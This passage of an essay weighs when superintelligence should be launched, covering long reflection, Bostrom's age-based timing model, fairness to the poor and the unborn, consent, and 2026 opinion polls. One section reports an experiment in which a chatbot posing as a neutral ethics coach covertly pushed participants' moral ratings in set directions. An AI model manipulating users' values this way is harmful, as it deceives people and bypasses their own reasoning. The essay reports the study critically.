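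If nobody fought, competed or expanded, people might adopt beliefs for worse reasons, such as enjoying them, looking good, or avoiding punishment by their neighbors. Larks thinks universities already suffer more from this than businesses do, because an academic's career depends on colleagues' opinions and a firm's survival doesn't. In an economy that didn't grow, one person could get richer only if others got poorer. People would then use moral arguments to win a larger share, and the most successful arguments would be the best propaganda. Japan cut itself off from most of the world for over two centuries, and Larks knows of no great intellectual advance that came from it.

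MacAskill has suggested that free migration could provide a check, since people tend to move to places where life is better. But he also wants to prevent any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, which might mean capping each country's population. Larks points out that the most attractive countries would then have to close their borders, and nobody could learn anything from where people wanted to go.

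Larks admits that advocates of reflection may never have meant to stop growth, and a ban on superintelligence alone would leave nearly all of this competition in place. The argument is also weaker than it seems, because competition rewards people more for being right about the physical world than for being good. Slave traders, for example, kept careful accounts and sailed excellent ships. Still, stagnant societies accepted slavery for thousands of years, and the campaign against it grew in a commercial, fast-changing one, which is some evidence for Larks's view. But those older societies were also poor and mostly illiterate, so a rich and educated society might do much better with a century of slow change.

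One of Larks's readers listed other ways a long period of reflection could go wrong. People might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first. They might get lost in virtual pleasures, or break down under the strangeness of it all and settle on some set of values just to be done. Most altruists also get their determination from seeing terrible things happen. If the worst problems had been solved or put on hold, people might keep putting off thinking about ethics. They would make fewer mistakes out of desperation, but they might care less.

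### Whether AI could speed reflection up

MacAskill's hope that AI could shorten the reflection depends on how good AI is at philosophy, which Dai and Davidson disagree about. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, suggest that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. The essay *Can AI do philosophy?*, which Forethought published, includes the argument that AI systems only have to get closer to the right answers than humans do to be useful. A superintelligent system might also work out how to train other systems to be good at philosophy.

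Other tools could help people act on what they already believe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, imagine personal assistants that remind people of their long-term values when they are about to act against them, and systems that help large groups negotiate. These would raise the chance that people heed the results of reflection, a part of p that better philosophy does not improve.

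But a tool that can help people reconsider their views can also push them towards a view chosen for them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot was instructed to act as a neutral ethics coach. Participants first rated how immoral an event was on a scale from 1 to 9. In conversations of about five minutes, the chatbot then had to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down without saying so. It was told to be polite, use questions and comparisons, and make the new rating "more justified and more reflective".

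The direction of the push depended only on the person's starting view, not on which view had the better arguments. So a lasting change of values after a thoughtful conversation is not evidence that the values have improved. An AI company could steer millions of people this way without their noticing, and each might feel they had reflected carefully. Even an honest assistant has to choose which argument to present first and how to word it, and those choices can affect the outcome.

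*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes letting AI systems do much of the reflecting and then make most high-stakes decisions. The systems would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and people would hand over only after testing them thoroughly and making sure they were aligned. For those decisions, nobody would need to persuade people to heed the conclusions, because the AIs would be deciding. But the handoff would be irreversible, so testing would have to catch any serious problems beforehand.

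*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* suggests that it might be fairly easy to train a system to reflect well on easy cases. Knowing that it would still do so once it became superintelligent is much harder, and the paper doubts that anyone could be confident of that. A delay would be useful if researchers spent it finding out, for instance by checking whether systems trained in different ways reach the same moral conclusions when nobody steers them. Agreement would not prove the conclusions right, since the systems might have learned the same prejudices from the same human writing, but persistent disagreement would be a good reason not to hand over to them.

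Faster philosophy would also shorten only part of the wait. Stefan Torges writes in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026) that "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." The case for letting Swiss women vote was much the same in 1959, when male voters rejected it, as in 1971, when they accepted it. An AI that could have made that case perfectly in 1959 might not have changed the result. In the twelve years between the votes, older voters died, younger ones joined the rolls, and many men got used to the idea.

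## Who bears the cost of waiting, and who decides

In 1959, Swiss men voted against letting women vote in national elections, and women who died before 1971 never got to. Delaying superintelligence would also harm some people much more than others. If governments postponed it by ten years and the launch then went well, most healthy thirty-year-olds would lose little, but most people now in their late eighties would have died before it. If a company launched it next year and the launch failed, the thirty-year-olds would lose far more than the older group.

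### The old and the young

The models that favor speed mostly treat humanity as one person with 40 years left to live. Near the end of his paper, Bostrom drops this simplification. He argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things being equal, want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. The old and the sick will probably die before a later, safer launch. People whose lives are hard lose less if a launch kills them and gain more if it works.

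His stopping rule, which is to launch once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), gives a rough idea of how far people's interests diverge. For a single person, m₀ is one divided by the number of years they can expect to live. Suppose r, the rate of safety progress, is again 0.1.

A man of about eighty might have eight years left, so his m₀ is 0.125, and he should accept a risk of up to 0.1243 / 0.225, or about 55%. A woman of about twenty might have 60 years left, so her m₀ is 0.0167, and she should accept a risk of up to 0.016 / 0.1167, or about 14%. If the risk is 50% today, he should want the launch now, and she should want to wait thirteen years.

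| Expected years left | Launch when risk reaches | Wait, if the risk is 50% now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | None |
| 8 | 55% | None |
| 20 | 33% | 4 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 60 | 14% | 13 years |

The woman and the man would each lose a lot if the other got their way. An immediate launch would give each of them 700 expected years, half of the 1,400 that a success would bring. Waiting thirteen years would raise her figure to about 985 but cut his to about 245, because he would have only a one-in-five chance of living to see the launch.

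Both of them should probably wait longer than the table shows, because the model overstates the risk of dying during a short delay for individuals too. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of dying this year, not the model's one in sixty. That is about as low as Bostrom expects everyone's death rate to be after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting until she starts to age, and she might sensibly wait two or three decades. An eighty-year-old's yearly chance of dying is roughly 6%, not the model's 12.5%, which lowers the risk he should accept to about 37%. He should then wait about three years, so the gap between their waiting times is wider than the table shows.

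The example also assumes that each of them cares only about their own life. Suppose instead that he is her grandfather and each values the other's years as much as their own. Both would then want the date that gives them the most years combined, which is a little under three years away. That is slightly later than he would choose for himself and ten years earlier than she would choose for herself.

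People's stated preferences may not match these calculations. Bostrom notes that people disagree about how dangerous AI is, that some care about future generations, and that some expect profit or fame from building it.

### Who counts as worse off

Many people think society should do more than add up everyone's years. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom gives the example of a hundred-dollar bill that could go to a poor woman or a rich man. The woman would usually get more use out of it, but he imagines that the rich man has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so that both would benefit equally. A prioritarian would still give it to the woman, because her life as a whole is going worse.

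Prioritarians give more weight to people who are worse off, and this can change the best launch date. If the grandfather's years count double, the best date for the pair is about nine months away instead of almost three years. If the granddaughter's count double, it is about six years away. Prioritarians therefore need to decide who is worse off, and Bostrom considers four ways of judging this by the length of people's lives.

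| What makes someone worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about seventy, the "full cup" | The young | Much later |

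He rejects the idea that having lived fewer years makes someone worse off. Suppose a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at thirty, and doctors have one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to fifty. The ten-year-old has lived less, but it is hard to see why that gives him a stronger claim to the drug, since both would otherwise die at thirty and both would gain the same twenty years.

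Counting total years treats the two patients equally. In rich countries it also gives extra weight to older people, because today's children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. Bostrom estimates that people now around eighty will have the shortest total lives. Centenarians have already lived longer than a newborn probably will. In poor countries, many children die before five, and he doesn't try to add up the weights. If doctors were going to defeat ageing in thirty years without superintelligence, everyone due to die before then would count as unlucky, and their extra weight would favor an earlier launch.

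On the full-cup view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living well beyond seventy adds little. A successful launch is then worth much less, because most of the 1,400 years add little. A woman of twenty has fifty years to go before she reaches seventy, and she will very probably get there without AI. A launch with a 19% risk would take away nine or ten of those years on average and give her very little in return. For a man of eighty, how long he lives hardly matters, although a launch could still make his remaining years better.

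Bostrom replies that this view confuses being old with being ill, lonely and in pain. If medicine restored people's health and their friends were still alive, he sees no reason why another year would stop being worth having at seventy. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life after seventy can be worth a great deal to the person living it. It also weakens his claim that sick people have less to lose, because most of these patients valued a year of poor health almost as highly as a healthy one. Their case for an early launch therefore rests on how little time they have left.

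His reply doesn't work against a related view, which philosophers of medicine call fair innings, that everyone has a claim to something like a normal lifespan and that patients who would otherwise miss it should come first. Someone with this view can agree that an eighty-year-old would enjoy another century and still think a twenty-year-old should not have to risk dying before seventy so that he can have it. Bostrom points out that if living to 500 became normal, a fair share would presumably grow to match, and people who died shortly before the launch would have missed more than 400 years of theirs. So whether fairness favors the young or the old and the sick depends on whether the standard is today's normal lifespan or the one that superintelligence would create.

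### Whether the poor would gain

Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, so the gap in average remaining years is much smaller, but Bostrom says it doesn't disappear. Poor people therefore have fewer years left on average as well as harder lives, and he thinks this strengthens the prioritarian case for speed.

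This assumes that the cures would reach them. A failed launch would kill a farmer in Malawi as surely as a banker in Zurich, but a successful one might not help her for decades. Let b be the chance that she gets the new medicine in time. If she has 40 years left, launching at once is better for her than never launching when

(1 − x) × (b × 1,400 + (1 − b) × 40) > 40

where x is the probability of failure. If b is 100%, this is Bostrom's original result, and the break-even risk is 97%. If b is 10%, it is 77%. If b is 1%, it is 25%, and if she is certain never to benefit, she should accept no risk at all. The rich banker, with a b close to 100%, could gain from a launch that was a very bad bet for her.

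The slow spread of HIV drugs is one reason to expect a low b in the poorest places, and in a June 2026 survey Pew Research Center found that Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain extra profit and glory. He leaves these questions outside his paper, though they matter more to the farmer than the launch date does. Raising b from 1% to 10% would increase her expected lifespan after a successful launch from about 54 years to 176, which is far more than a decade of safety research could do for her. Governments that want to hurry for the sake of the poor would have a much better case if they first made a binding commitment to share the cures. They could also save many of the poorest people during a delay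 with medicines that already exist.

### People and animals outside the count

Bostrom's sum includes everyone now alive, even newborns and people with advanced dementia. It leaves out animals, future people and any digital minds that AI companies might create. It also counts benefits for some poor people who would never receive them.

| Who | What they could lose if the launch is late | What they could lose if the launch is rushed |
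|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals | More generations on factory farms, if AI would have ended them | A cheaper and larger meat industry that nobody can end |
| Wild animals | Help with disease and hunger, if people would have offered any | Their habitats, if AI systems put the land to other uses |
| Future people | A slightly later start to a long future | Any future, or a free one |
| Digital minds | Possible good lives that begin later | Protection from suffering that nobody had time to design |
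| People whom the benefits would miss | Very little | Their lives, along with everyone else's |

Farmed animals complicate any argument about when to launch a superintelligence. The chickens farmers are now raising for meat will be dead long before anyone launches one. The animals that a delay would harm do not exist yet, and most of them would never hatch if AI closed the farms. On a strict person-affecting view, waiting does not wrong them. The case for hurrying on their behalf depends on thinking that it is better to prevent a miserable life from starting, which most people believe about chickens as well as children.

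Not waiting also harms people in ways unrelated to extinction. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people in a 37-country Pew survey were pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality. A 58-year-old truck driver who loses his job to AI may never find another that pays as well, even if AI later cures his cancer. A slower launch might let him retire first.

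Babies, animals and people not yet born cannot vote. The law usually appoints someone to act for them. A child's guardian is supposed to consider what is good for the child rather than what the guardian would like. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can review what public bodies do but cannot overrule them. Animals have weaker protection. In 2022, New York's highest court ruled by five votes to two that Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, had no right to the legal procedure that people use to challenge their imprisonment.

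In the debate over AI, no official has the job of acting for any of these groups, so anyone who finds them useful can claim to represent them. Supporters of delay cite future generations, and supporters of speed cite the sick. An honest guardian would often give a less convenient answer. A guardian for future people would usually put safety well ahead of speed, but would also object to a pause that might become permanent. A guardian for farmed animals would ask whether the AI's owners intended to close the farms, and if they did not, would have no reason to care about the launch date. A newborn and her great-grandmother with dementia would need separate guardians, because one has perhaps eighty years left and the other three.

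### Killing some people to save others

One reader objected that Bostrom's simplest model gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom replied that the model measures only life expectancy, but that doesn't explain why the second launch looks so much worse.

The reader had tried to remove every other difference between the two launches. If it seems unfair for somebody to choose the survivors, a lottery could choose them, drawing whole families at a time so that none are split up. Each person's odds would then be the same in both cases, yet the lottery still looks like mass murder. Bostrom answered that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results, and that some egalitarians object to unequal results too. That is true but a poor reason to prefer the gamble.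 If equal results mattered most, killing everyone would be better than killing 97%, and hardly any egalitarian believes that.

A better explanation is that the lottery's organizers would kill some people for the benefit of others. In a shared gamble, each person risks their own life for their own chance of a longer one, like a patient who agrees to surgery. But this defense works only if the gamble is in each person's interest. When the risk is 50%, an immediate launch suits the grandfather, but his granddaughter would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 14%. Launching now exposes her to an extra 36 percentage points of risk for his benefit. She may still be better off than if nobody ever launched, but she has a complaint against anyone who refused to wait. If they wait the thirteen years that suit her, he will probably die first, so he has a complaint too.

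If doing harm needs more justification than allowing it, his complaint may be weaker than hers. But a government that had forcibly stopped a willing company could not so easily say that it only let him die.

### Consent to launch and consent to wait

Häggström thinks a launch would be the most momentous action in human history and should have at least the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent might be too much, since it would amount to a ban. He thinks Bostrom's silence on consent suggests a shockingly elitist attitude, and he worries that the head of an AI company might launch without asking anybody.

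His proposal is closer to a democratic vote than to medical consent. A surgeon needs each patient's agreement, and a vote by 60% of the ward would not allow her to operate on the other 40%. But a launch cannot exempt the people who refuse, so the only way to respect every refusal is never to launch. A majority vote is the fairest substitute available, and it would give far more people a say than a decision by a company's board alone.

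Getting informed consent would be hard. No institution can hold a worldwide vote, and many governments would not let their citizens answer freely. No one could tell voters the odds either, because some experts think a launch would almost certainly kill everyone and others think the danger is tiny. A patient who heard such different estimates from two surgeons would probably ask for more tests.

The result of a vote on the launch date would also depend on who could vote. If everybody voted for the date that gave them the longest expected life, the date preferred by the middle voter would beat any other in a head-to-head contest. Suppose the middle person in the whole population has 45 years left to live and the middle adult has 36. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 0.1 a year, the whole population would choose to wait more than ten years, and adults alone would choose eight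 and a half. Leaving out children would bring the launch forward by almost two years, although they would live with the result the longest.

People who would die during a ten-year pause haven't agreed to wait, either. If a launch needs majority consent, a pause that leads to millions of deaths seems to need it too. But if both needed consent and neither had it, both would be forbidden, so one has to be the default. Sunstein found the same problem with strict precaution, which can forbid every option.

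There are good reasons to make waiting the default. A dying patient who takes an untested drug risks only her own life. Even so, an American appeals court ruled in 2007 that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to such drugs, although Congress made them easier to get in 2018. A dying patient who wants a superintelligence launched is asking to risk everyone else's life as well, so her claim is weaker. People who regret waiting can also vote again next year, but they cannot undo a launch.

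Still, voting again next year would not help the people who die this year, so they deserve more than to be told that waiting is the default. When a government takes someone's land to build a road, it pays the owner, even if the road is clearly a good idea. Similarly, a government that imposes a pause for everyone's safety could owe something to the people who lose most by it. It could spend more on medical research, keep narrower AI tools available to scientists, and ensure dying patients get proper pain relief. These measures would not fully make up for losing centuries of life, but they would reduce the loss and show that the government took it seriously.

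The current default is close to the opposite of the one Häggström wants. In most countries, a company can build more powerful AI systems without asking voters, while elected politicians would have to defend a binding pause in public. A pause would therefore usually have more democratic support than a launch. But this support would come mainly from a few powerful countries. If the United States and China agreed on a ten-year delay, voters in India and Nigeria would have no say, though many of the people who died waiting would be from those countries.

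### What people say about the pace of AI

Americans have answered questions about speed several times in 2026, and few of them want AI to go faster.

| Poll of Americans, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, which also reports that 16% were not sure. The other two rows come from YouGov (2026) and from Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In the September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

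Polls suggest that age makes little consistent difference to how Americans feel about the pace of AI, although the old would be the least likely to complain about speed if people followed the interests Bostrom describes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that between 61% and 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the YouGov poll, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say so, at 79%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the September poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

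Income doesn't fit the prediction either. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years. Among people with high incomes, 34% expected a positive effect and 24% a negative one. Among people with low incomes, who supposedly have more to gain, 17% expected a positive effect, 32% expected a negative one, and 27% weren't sure. Poorer Americans may be thinking about work, since Tech Newsday reports that 56% of people in households earning under $50,000 were worried about losing jobs to AI, compared with 47% in richer households. Like the farmer in Malawi, they may also doubt that the benefits will reach them.

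Comparisons between countries show the reverse pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more positive about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. According to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in rich countries where many use AI every day tend to be more afraid of the future. Pew Research Center's earlier survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*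 (2025), found more people concerned than excited.

These international surveys asked how people felt about AI, but someone can like a chatbot and still want companies to slow down. Politico asked directly about speed in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a Russian-language news report, Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, gives the results. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% of people wanted AI slowed to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models for the benefits. Across the six countries, 55% to 65% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

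More people want to slow down than to speed up in all six countries, but those who want to slow down are at most a slim majority in any of them. The six countries contain only about 8% of the world's population. Häggström would find no solid majority for a launch in these results, and a government would find none for a long pause.

Many people seem to want AI development slowed but not stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans took this position, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The finding most relevant to a launch is in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), which reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

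These polls didn't ask people to choose between launch dates. A man with eight years left to live might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast because he worries about his grandson's job. He might answer differently if the pollster told him that waiting thirteen years would probably mean dying before the cure arrived, and differently again if he also heard that launching now had an even chance of killing his grandson.
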